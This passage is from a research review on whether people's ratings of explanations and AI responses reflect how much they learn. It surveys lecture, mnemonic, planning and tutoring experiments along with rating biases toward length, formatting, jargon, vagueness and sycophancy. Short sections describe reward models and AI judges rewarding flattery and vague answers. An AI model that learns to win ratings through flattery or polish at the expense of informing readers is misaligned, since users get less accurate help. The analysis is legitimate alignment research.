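A response can also fail to inform because it is false, and readers may not notice. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) cite a popular German physics video that introduces force by saying that a car has a lot of it. In physics, an object doesn't have or store force, but many learners think it does. By June 2021 the video had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

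To test the effect of such explanations, the researchers made two videos about force that were similar in length and comprehensibility. One was correct, while the other taught that a moving object stores force and needs force to keep going, which fits the everyday experience that a bicycle stops when the rider stops pedaling. They randomly assigned the videos to 149 first-semester trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics.

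Those who saw the false video had more misconceptions and less correct knowledge afterward. They were just as convinced as the others that the explanation was correct and comprehensible, that they had understood it and that they needed no further teaching on the topic. Because the false video matched everyday experience, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected it to make viewers more convinced that they had understood, but it did not.

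If these students had rated the correct and false videos, their sense of understanding would have given them no reason to prefer either. Outside the experiment, someone giving a false explanation may have an advantage that the experiment's design removed, because they can leave out whatever makes the truth complicated.

### Student ratings and what students learn over a course

All these experiments test people within a day. Universities have collected student evaluations of teaching for decades, and some have data on how the same students did months or years later.

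Most of the older evidence comes from multisection studies, in which several instructors teach parallel sections of one course and all the students take the same exam. Researchers can then check whether the sections that rated their instructor more highly also did better. In 1981 the psychologist Peter Cohen combined 41 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and exam performance. For a long time this was the main argument that students learn more from instructors they rate highly.

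Bob Uttl and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed this evidence in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and reached the opposite conclusion. Small studies had reported moderate or large correlations, while large ones had found little or no correlation. This pattern suggests that small studies that found weak correlations often went unpublished. A correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant in a study of ten sections, but only 0.20 in a study of 100. If journals prefer significant results, published small studies will report large correlations even when the true one is close to zero. The team's updated meta-analysis found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

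Another weakness of multisection studies is that students often choose their sections. If stronger students pick popular instructors, or if students who expect good grades give better ratings, the correlation will be positive even if the instructors didn't cause it.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West used data from the US Air Force Academy to avoid the problem of students choosing their professors and courses. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and gives everyone in a course the same exams. It also requires certain follow-on courses, so weaker students can't avoid the subject later. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each professor added to students' results in the introductory course and, separately, in the more advanced follow-on courses.

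Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, as in the older studies. But these professors' students did worse, on average, in the follow-on courses, and ratings were negatively correlated with how much a professor contributed to later results. Students of less experienced professors without doctorates tended to do better in the introductory course and worse in the follow-on courses. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (2014), Michela Braga and colleagues found a similar negative relationship between ratings and later performance at Bocconi University in Milan, where students were also randomly assigned to teachers. They found that ratings also varied with the weather.

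The disagreement over student evaluations is therefore partly about when to measure learning. Ratings may be a fair guide to performance on the next exam but a bad guide to what remains useful afterwards. One explanation is that some professors prepare students narrowly for the exam, and students reward them for the resulting grades. Another is that demanding professors build a deeper understanding that students don't appreciate until later, if at all. Neither explanation requires students to mistake fluent teaching for learning, so these studies don't test whether they do. The studies do suggest that ratings may match the results of a test straight after a lesson but not those of a later one.

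However, a delay before testing doesn't always hurt results for the version people prefer. In the experiments with 22-minute lectures, the fluent instructor's only significant advantage appeared after a day.

### How far the results support each claim

More evidence supports the weaker claim, that ratings barely track how much people learn. Changing how a lecture was delivered reliably changed students' opinion of the instructor but usually had little effect on their scores. People were equally confident after false and correct explanations. The large multisection studies found almost no relationship between ratings and exam results.

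In all three of the 22-minute lecture experiments, students who predicted higher scores did get higher scores, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44. These correlations compare students who watched the same lecture, so, like the correlation of 0.42 from memory research, they don't measure how well anyone can tell which of two versions teaches more. Students who are generally good at tests can predict that they will do well whichever lecture they see.

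The evidence is too mixed to support the strong claim that people, as a general rule, tend to prefer the version that teaches less. The main evidence for it comes from the Harvard experiment, the first experiment with the expressive teacher and the studies of follow-on courses. In the medical school trial and the experiments by Wilford and colleagues, people preferred the version that taught more.

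People may be most likely to prefer a less informative lesson when they dislike the part they learn from. In both the Harvard and the medical school trials, removing the practice reduced learning. The Harvard students found the practice frustrating and preferred the lesson without it, while the medical students enjoyed it and preferred the lesson with it. If that is right, training a model on ratings would push it most strongly to drop the exercises that readers find hard, and much less to drop the ones they enjoy.

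### What carries over to someone rating AI text

Text has no voice or gestures, and the halting deliveries in these experiments were extreme. Language models rarely write the way a lecturer sounds when he mumbles and loses the thread, so two AI responses will usually differ much less in fluency than the lectures did. The move from video to text may matter less than one would expect, since Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer cite a 2022 experiment in which written and video explanations led to the same amount of learning and the same belief of having understood. Blurrier slides made no difference, which is a reason not to assume that every kind of ease affects ratings. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, a post on the blog Improve with Metacognition, argues that contrived visual effects like this from the laboratory are unlikely to harm real studying,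 and recommends research on instructors' delivery as more realistic.

The Harvard result is harder to apply to raters because the active class required effort from everyone in the room. A response can ask its reader to work something out, as response B does, but it can't make them do it. A rater with many comparisons to finish may skip the exercise and read on to the answer. They would then experience neither the Harvard students' frustration nor the benefit, and might mark the response down simply because it is longer or doesn't give the answer at once.

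Raters also usually see both responses together, whereas students in the delivery experiments saw only one version. The Harvard students experienced both methods, but on different days and with different topics. Direct comparison may help raters a little, but it could equally draw their attention to differences in polish that they would not notice if they read only one response.

The question raters are asked may matter more than any of this. Asking which of two responses is better is more like asking how effective an instructor was than asking someone to predict a test score. In the lecture experiments, fluency had a large and consistent effect on ratings of the instructor but often no detectable effect on predicted scores. If the same is true of text, ordinary preference ratings use one of the questions most sensitive to polish.

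Finally, the students were judging their own learning, while a paid rater often has to judge for someone else. A user who asks a chatbot to explain something new and then clicks thumbs-up is in much the same position as the Harvard students. A physicist hired to compare explanations of force would spot the misconception that the trainee teachers missed, and so would judge accuracy much better. But the physicist would learn nothing from either explanation. With no feeling of learning to go by, the physicist could only guess what someone else would learn, like the people tapping out songs.

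## Do people prefer the AI responses that help them most?

The lecture experiments tested teaching by people. Other researchers have tested whether people prefer the AI-written material that helps them most, by collecting people's ratings or choices and then measuring how well those people did with the material. Their measures of help range from remembering a word a few minutes later to answering a trivia question with instructions on the screen.

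### Mnemonics that students liked and mnemonics that worked

A keyword mnemonic links an unfamiliar word to a simpler one that sounds similar. For example, "benevolent", which means kind, sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Nishant Balepur and colleagues tested AI-written mnemonics in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), the paper that proposed the term "observed preference". They had a language model write two mnemonics for each of 1,000 words that people study for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam.

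Over three months, 45 students learned words from this list with a flashcard app. The app showed a word, and the student typed its definition. After a wrong answer, the student saw one of the two mnemonics, rated it from 1 to 5, and saw the word again later in the session. After a right answer, the student saw both mnemonics and chose the one they thought would help them learn best.

The ratings and choices are expressed preferences. To find the observed preference, the researchers counted how many turns students needed to get a word right with each mnemonic, and treated the mnemonic with the lower average as better. Students saw only the word when they answered, so this measures how well each mnemonic informed them, though over minutes rather than days.

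The study produced 2,684 preferences across all three kinds. The researchers excluded ties and measured how often two kinds of preference favored the same mnemonic. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their agreement rates and sample sizes.

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Pairs of mnemonics | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 67.5% | 80 | 57% to 77% |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 | 39% to 62% |
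| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 | 29% to 53% |

Students' ratings and choices agreed more often than chance, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings favored the mnemonic that worked better only about half the time. Students chose the mnemonic that taught less in 35 of 59 pairs, and the one that taught more in the other 40.7%. A split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time even if choices had no connection with learning, so this is weak evidence that people tend to prefer the response that informs less.

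If the lower figure for choices is real, it might be because students chose between mnemonics just after typing the correct definition, when they still had the answer in mind. Koriat and Bjork found that people in this position overrate connections that the question alone would not bring to mind. The students may have overrated some mnemonics in the same way.

The researchers also compared each student's rating of a mnemonic with the number of turns that student needed to learn the word. The correlation was −0.06, which is close to zero. If students could tell what was helping them, higher ratings would go with fewer turns, and the correlation would be clearly negative. The observed correlation may be weak partly because words differ in difficulty, and a student can need several turns to learn a hard word even with a good mnemonic.

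The measure of learning was also rough. The average pair had 3.57 responses of a given kind, so a mnemonic's learning score often came from one or two students. Balepur and colleagues still considered ratings useful because they help to exclude bizarre or offensive mnemonics, which can be memorable, so they later trained their model on a combination of all three kinds of preference.

### Plans for answering questions

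The same group ran a larger study, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, with step-by-step plans for answering 300 questions. Half were multi-step arithmetic problems, and half were trivia questions that required combining several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question without giving away any answers. Each of the 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random, a step at a time, along with a calculator or a search tool, and had three minutes to answer.

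Because the researchers assigned the plans at random, people often had to use the one they had rejected, and the study could measure how much each plan helped. Comparing average scores could still mislead if stronger participants happened to get one plan more often. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time. They treated a question with plan A and the same question with plan B as two separate items. In this model,

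probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the item separates people of different skill.

Suppose γ is 1 and the question has a difficulty of 0 with plan A and 1 with plan B. A person with a skill of 1 would succeed 73% of the time with A and 50% of the time with B. A person with a skill of −1 would succeed 27% of the time with A and 12% with B. If only the weaker person used A and only the stronger person used B, the raw scores would be 27% for A and 50% for B, so B would look better even though it is the worse plan for both people. The model can correct for this because it also uses each person's results on other questions.

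A second equation does the same for the time people took when they answered correctly. Both equations share one estimate of difficulty, so a plan counts as more helpful if it makes people more accurate, faster or both. Plain averages led to the same conclusion.

They then tested how well different signals predicted which plan had helped people more, counting a tie as half right.

| Signal | Arithmetic | Trivia |
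|---|---|---|
| Plan most participants chose | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that worked better for GPT-4o itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Plan with the higher score from a reward model (range of six) | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

GPT-4o predicted what would help people slightly better than the people themselves did, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that someone who doesn't have to do the task may judge it with less bias. All these models are old by current standards, and newer ones might do better.

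In trivia, all six reward models predicted people's choices, which they matched 60% to 66% of the time, better than they predicted which responses helped. One would expect this, and the researchers say it of their models in general, but in arithmetic it holds for only two of the six. Two others predicted help better than choices, and the remaining two predicted both equally well.

The researchers also had GPT-4o work through the plans as an agent, using its own calculator and search tools. The reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent only about 40% of the time on average, and all six were below 50% for both types of question. This is the study's clearest sign that the reward models tended to prefer the less helpful plan, but it concerns what helps a model rather than a person.

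### What made a plan look helpful

To find out what people were responding to, the researchers measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap in wording with the question, the variety of vocabulary, and a standard readability score. They used the differences in these features between paired plans to predict which plan people would prefer and which would help.

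The features accounted for 12% of the variation in participants' preferences in arithmetic and 14% in trivia. They accounted for more of the variation in the combined preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models (37% in arithmetic and 58% in trivia), but little of the variation in how much a plan helped people (about zero in arithmetic and 5% in trivia). These percentages are adjusted for the number of features.

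Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. Such plans helped more in trivia, but plan length made no detectable difference in arithmetic. Participants also favored trivia plans that repeated words from the question and arithmetic plans with repetitive wording, though neither feature predicted how much a plan helped. In trivia, plans with worse readability scores were slightly more helpful, possibly because they were more specific.

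The researchers read all 129 cases in which most participants had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was how many three-point shots per game a basketball player averaged if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots per game. One plan was to subtract 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots from the season total, convert the remaining 135 points into 45 three-point shots, and divide by 15 games. The other was to divide the total by 15 first, which gives 23 points per game, then subtract 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three three-point shots.

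Both plans are correct. Most participants preferred the first, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second. The researchers think people chose the more familiar method. The first plan also involves larger numbers, which makes mistakes more likely, and this is easy to overlook before doing the calculations.

Other failures were almost impossible to foresee. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, most people preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films." Five people who followed the preferred plan typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by GPT-4o, that used the least helpful plans. Most had gone wrong while carrying out a valid step, so checking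 every step for accuracy would not have caught these failures.

### What the agreement rates can establish

The agreement rate for plans, 52% on 150 questions, has a 95% interval of about 44% to 60%. The interval for trivia is about 48% to 64%, and the pooled rate is 53.8%, with an interval of about 48% to 59%. These results make the strong claim, that people usually prefer the less helpful response, unlikely for plans, because the rate would then be well below 50%. They are consistent with the weak claim, that preferences are barely related to what helps.

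However, participants used each plan only about seven times on average, so the plan that helped more in the study may not be the more helpful one. Suppose the study identifies the better plan 65% of the time and participants identify it 70% of the time, with independent errors. The study and the participants would then agree 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35), which is almost exactly the result for trivia. People may therefore be better judges than the agreement rates suggest.

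Random error would also pull a reversal towards 50%. If participants picked the worse plan 70% of the time, the same assumptions would give an agreement rate of 44%. This is below the pooled interval, so the plans study is evidence against a strong reversal. The mnemonic study had fewer pairs and a rougher measure, so it can't rule one out.

In the plans study, some people received the plan they had chosen, and others the one they had rejected. Comparing these groups tests people's choices without having to identify the better plan in each pair. Across the 4,388 attempts to follow a plan, the two groups rarely differed detectably in accuracy or speed. If people had been good at choosing helpful plans, those who got their choice should have done better. The result also counts against the idea that people pick plans that suit them personally, even if those plans don't suit others.

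The two plans in a pair were usually both reasonable, because the researchers had checked them by hand. They also included some comparisons where one plan was clearly wrong, to test whether participants were paying attention, and dropped the seven people who failed. In the mnemonic study, only two of 47 students failed a similar test. People can evidently recognize a bad response when the difference is large, but their preferences become a poor guide when both responses are competent, as is increasingly the case for raters of advanced models.

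### When AI judges stand in for raters

Developers often have a language model score responses because it is cheaper than asking people. In the human trial by Ai and colleagues on diagnosing faulty circuits, explanations that AI judges had rated highly gave learners no measurable advantage.

The trial taught a strategy for finding a fault with as few tests as possible. The best test comes closest to splitting the remaining possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits. People scored points based on how much information their chosen test would provide relative to the best available test.

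Several language models worked together to write explanations of the strategy. Three AI judges scored these explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and rated them above hand-written templates from earlier research, even though some of those templates had helped people learn in experiments. Some high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, so the researchers checked the top quarter by hand and chose correct ones for the trial.

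Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received the AI explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. They then chose tests for circuits, for a system of water pipes with a blockage, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

High scores from AI judges therefore did not guarantee a benefit. But the expert explanations made no significant difference overall either, so the trial may have been too small, or the strategy too hard to convey in a short text. The trial also doesn't show that lower-scoring explanations would have taught more.

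In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers attribute this to length, since the experts kept to the main rule while the AI explanations were well organized but wordy. The result needs to be confirmed in a new trial because so few people were divided among three groups. It also doesn't show that the judges preferred the less informative of two texts, because they used the expert explanations as reference answers when scoring the others.

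### An essay, a chatbot and a game

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting the same five facts about recycling or public transit. They randomly gave 43 people an AI-written essay, a conversation with a chatbot or a text-based adventure game. Immediately afterwards, participants rated how much they had learned, and 24 hours later they took a quiz on the five facts.

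| Format | Self-rated learning (out of 5) | Quiz score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.29 | 2.93 |
| Essay | 4.07 | 2.07 |
| Game | 3.30 | 2.60 |

The researchers emphasize that people felt they had learned less from the game than from the essay but remembered more from the game. The chatbot came first in both ratings and quiz scores, so the two measures differ only in the order of the essay and the game.

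The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 14 or 15 people per format. The game took an average of 13 minutes and the chatbot almost 10, while people could finish the essay much sooner, so any real advantage for the game might come from spending longer with the facts. The study's design fits the definition of informing better than the others do, because people took the quiz a day later without the material, but the study is too small to support either claim.

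### A tutor that people liked and learned from

A trial from November 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who could not yet write an equation for the length of a fence around a field. The participants practiced on three problems and received one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct answer. A second also saw a general explanation, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of their own mistake as well. A fourth group talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked simpler questions until they found it or ran out of attempts.

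Everyone then rated the feedback, judged how well the session had prepared them, and took a test. The scores below are for three harder versions of the practice problems.

| Feedback | Rated helpfulness (out of 6) | Judgment of learning (out of 6) | Test score | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 4.18 | 3.80 | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| General explanation | 4.43 | 3.85 | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
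| Added AI explanation of the mistake | 4.77 | 4.14 | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Questions from an AI tutor | 5.03 | 4.67 | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

People who worked with the tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that only read explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, and thought they had learned more. The researchers had predicted no gain in learning and expected the extra effort to put people off.

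This fits the explanation suggested by the Harvard and medical school trials, that people prefer less informative teaching mainly when they dislike the part they learn from. The tutor made people do the work but also helped them succeed, leading them to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes.

The evidence for a gain in learning is modest. The difference in scores was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and did not extend to two other test questions that went beyond the practice problems. The test also came immediately after the practice. Working with the tutor took almost twice as long, and spending that time on more practice problems might have worked equally well.

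The groups that only read explanations give some support to the weak claim. When an explanation of the person's own mistake was added, average ratings were higher and test scores were lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Asher and colleagues also report that explanations generally made people feel they had learned more without reliably raising their scores. But their calculation includes the group with the tutor, which accounts for much of the effect. People who read only the general explanation rated their learning at 3.85, barely above the 3.80 for those who saw just the correct answer.

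Ratings can also be so generous that they carry little information. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, 94% of the 332 people who rated the AI feedback called it helpful, though the share could be lower among everyone who received it. The feedback produced a statistically significant gain in only two of the seven lessons for trainee tutors. When nearly everyone clicks "helpful," a developer can't use the clicks to find the lessons where the feedback worked.

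### Help with finishing and help with learning

Participants in the plans study didn't have to remember anything, so their poor predictions can't come from mistaking ease of reading for lasting memory. They had to guess how a plan would work before trying it, and they often guessed wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' preferences with their productivity, so help again meant finishing a task. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* cites their work as also showing that preferences and help can disagree.

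People may correctly judge that a response will help them finish a task, yet learn little from it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes a school mathematics experiment in which students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test. A version of the chatbot that gave hints raised practice results by 127% without improving test scores. A student who rated either chatbot by how much it helped with the exercises would have been right to rate it highly.

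Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months and found a similar pattern. Students began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among those who had started with changes among those who had not. Using AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but lowered scores on monthly closed-book exams by 20% within six months. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes around the time students started using AI could have contributed.

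Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports that AI improved students' performance on a programming task, but their understanding of the concepts was neither significantly better nor significantly worse than that of students with traditional resources.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two AI responses, so they don't measure how often people prefer the response they learn more from. But they do show why raters need to be told which kind of help to judge. Raters who judge a response by whether it solves the immediate problem can rate it accurately and still reward a model for doing the work that students would have learned from.

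A study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea seems to show that students can feel they learned more while scoring lower on a test. According to the university's announcement, *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* (Asia Research News), the researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o while reading new material, solving problems or checking their answers. Students who used it to solve problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it to understand the material. Within the problem-solving group, students who usually relied heavily on AI scored lower than the others but felt they had learned more and were more satisfied.

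The study was published in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026, according to Illingworth's *You Did Not Learn That With AI* (2026), which describes these as the students who "leaned on the tool hardest." That sounds as if heavier use during the experiment caused the lower scores, but the announcement refers to how much students usually relied on AI. Lee and Joo's *Leveraging Generative AI in Education*, apparently an earlier report of the same project with 94 participants, also compared people by their existing dependency. The researchers did not assign anyone to be dependent on AI, and students who already struggle may rely on it more. Because the result compares different kinds of students using the same tool, it is poor evidence about which of two responses a given student would prefer or learn more from.

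Reviews of the wider literature are also less negative than the Chinese exam results. In *Generative artificial intelligence in higher education*, An, Koh and Liu examined 39 studies of how university students use AI for learning. They found that measured learning outcomes were mostly positive, while students' perceptions of what they had learned varied.

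## Which features raise ratings, and what training does with them

In the plans study, people preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, but votes on ordinary chatbot answers mostly favor the longer answer. Researchers have also measured how ratings vary with formatting, tone, technical vocabulary and citations. Some vary mainly one feature of a response, which can show that the feature caused a preference. Others compare features across thousands of users' votes, which can show only a correlation. None of these measurements includes a test of what readers learned, so a feature that raises ratings could help readers, harm them or do neither.

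### Assertive tone and technical vocabulary

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use technical or simple language. Paid raters scored the quality of the responses, and a separate group marked their errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

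| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the errors, and they missed far more when a response sounded authoritative. They thought the unsure responses contained more errors than the authoritative ones, but the researchers found about half as many in the unsure responses. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind and concede that they were not strictly unbiased, so their error rates are approximate.

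Quality scores correlated strongly with how assertive other raters found a response (0.68) and less strongly with how complex they found it (0.53). The first correlation may exist only because good responses sound more assertive. But the instructions to be assertive or technical raised quality scores slightly, and the instruction to sound unsure produced the lowest scores, although it may also have made the content worse.

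A general impression can also affect judgments of specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly called these responses irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. In a separate analysis of overall quality scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

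Technical vocabulary has a less consistent effect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to add jargon, and people favored jargon less in these pairs than in the existing data. One rewrite turned a plain sentence about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis," so raters may have been reacting to much heavier jargon than they usually see.

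### Length and formatting

On Scale AI's chat platform, users could vote for one of two responses or for a tie. A response that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for length in about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. The preference was less than half as strong when users wanted to look up a fact. Hosking and colleagues' raters also preferred longer responses, but only until repetition became a problem.

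People also like structure. In existing comparisons examined by Bharadwaj and colleagues, when only one response used formatting such as lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also turned prose into lists, and the results support a causal effect. Reward models, which judge responses, rated the list higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

### Citations

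Users of Search Arena tended to prefer responses that cited more sources. To find out whether the sources had to support the text, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check the cited pages in about 800 conversations, then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with users' votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a response with one standard deviation more of either kind would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

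The researchers suggest that the presence of citations alone may influence users. But a model that searches more widely may both cite more pages and write a better answer, and the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the better answer. Adding irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would show whether citations alone influence users.

### Reward models can exaggerate what raters like

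A developer trains on a model's predictions of raters' choices rather than on the choices themselves, and the predictions can depend on a feature more than the choices did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 pairs of responses in which one version had more of it. A model made one version by rewriting an original answer and the other by rewriting that version back, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

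On average, people slightly disliked responses with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to prefer them (+0.36). Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for vagueness and jargon they disagreed more than half the time.

Of the features that raise ratings, vagueness matters most to whether a response informs. The researchers define it as making many broad claims that cover a topic superficially instead of a few specific ones. A vague answer to "What are the health benefits of exercise?" might list weight, body composition, general health and well-being without explaining how exercise affects any of them. Readers would have little to use later, but a rater would find few definite statements to fault. The researchers think this may be how the bias toward vague answers gets into training data.

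The pattern was different for sycophancy, where reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did (roughly 50% of the time). General-purpose language models acting as judges preferred them about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore add a bias that the raters didn't have.

### Adjusting rankings for style

Leaderboards can try to separate style from substance statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, did this. The usual Bradley-Terry formula predicts votes from the difference between two models' scores. The adjusted version adds a term for style:

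log-odds that A beats B = (score of A's model − score of B's model) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The analysis uses all the votes to estimate the scores together with γ, which measures how much extra style affects the vote when the two models are equally strong. Including this term removes credit from a model's score for votes that its length or formatting can explain.

LMSYS expressed the difference in length between two responses as a fraction of their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS did the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, then rescaled all four features to make their coefficients comparable.

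| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | With formatting only | With length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | |

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length explained far more of the votes than formatting did.

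The table also shows that lists seem more than three times as influential when the formula leaves out length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. An unmeasured cue can distort the results in the same way, or it can remain in the models' scores and be mistaken for substance.

Later analyses found cues that the first one had missed. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the ranking changed again, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Scale AI found that users preferred responses that took longer to load. The company suggests that users associated the wait with more careful thinking, but warns that an unmeasured feature could explain the result. In the memory research described earlier, people felt better able to retain information from web pages that loaded faster, so a cue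 like waiting time can count for or against a text depending on what people think it means.

A feature's effect on ratings also depends on the request, which a single coefficient can't capture. In Arena's data, very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

Adjusting for length can also remove credit for useful detail. Suppose one model includes worked examples in its explanations, a rival doesn't, and the first model wins 62% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.5. Its responses are 1.5 units longer on the rescaled measure. With LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249, the adjustment subtracts about 0.37, leaving an advantage of 0.13, or a win rate of 53%. The calculation would be the same if the extra text were padding. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may really be better, for example when they include step-by-step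 reasoning.

An adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if responses had the same length and formatting. It doesn't measure how readers would do on a test. If those votes don't depend on how much people learn, adjusting for style won't make the ranking reflect learning.

### Correcting the training data

Developers can also correct for style before training. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a particular feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained reward models further on these pairs. The models' average rate of disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark did not drop.

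The improvement was mostly in vagueness and jargon. For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original reward models had rewarded lists about as much as people did and training on the new data made them reward lists less. For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The method can reduce a known bias, but someone has to name the feature and decide how much of it is too much. Measuring agreement with raters can't determine how many lists would be best for learning.

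### The value of style

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert argues that style is part of what readers get from an answer, not a superficial distraction, and that people have good reasons to want answers that are pleasant to read. Lambert also points out that answers don't always have to be long to do well with users. Meta's Llama 3 models did very well on Arena, and the usual explanation is that they were more succinct and clever than other models of their time.

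Some experiments described earlier support this view as it applies to learning. In the lightning lesson, students who read clear text did much better with highlighting than without it, and in one lecture study, fluent delivery made students more interested in the subject. A friendly, well-organized explanation may inform more people because more of them finish it.

Not every feature that raises ratings is a bias to remove. A developer may reasonably want to reward both pleasure and learning, but ratings combine the two in unknown proportions, and training will favor whichever is easier to increase.

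### When better ratings mean less learning

A small model shows when selecting for ratings would reduce learning. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate from any study. Suppose that each response has a learning value q and an appearance value a, and that

rating = q + b·a

Both values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number b is the weight raters give to appearance relative to learning, and r is the correlation between appearance and learning among the responses a developer can choose from.

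Choosing higher-rated responses raises average learning if the rating and q tend to go up together, that is, if their covariance is positive. The covariance of q with itself is its variance, 1, and the covariance of b·a with q is b·r. The total is

covariance of rating and learning = 1 + b·r

Selecting for ratings therefore raises learning when 1 + b·r is positive and lowers it when the sum is negative. Because r is never below −1, the sum in this model can be negative only if appearance counts for more than learning (b > 1) and conflicts with it (r < 0). With b = 2, the sum is negative when r is below −0.5.

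If the values follow bell curves, the model also gives the size of the effect. A response rated one standard deviation above average will on average differ in learning by (1 + b·r) / √(1 + b² + 2b·r). For b = 2:

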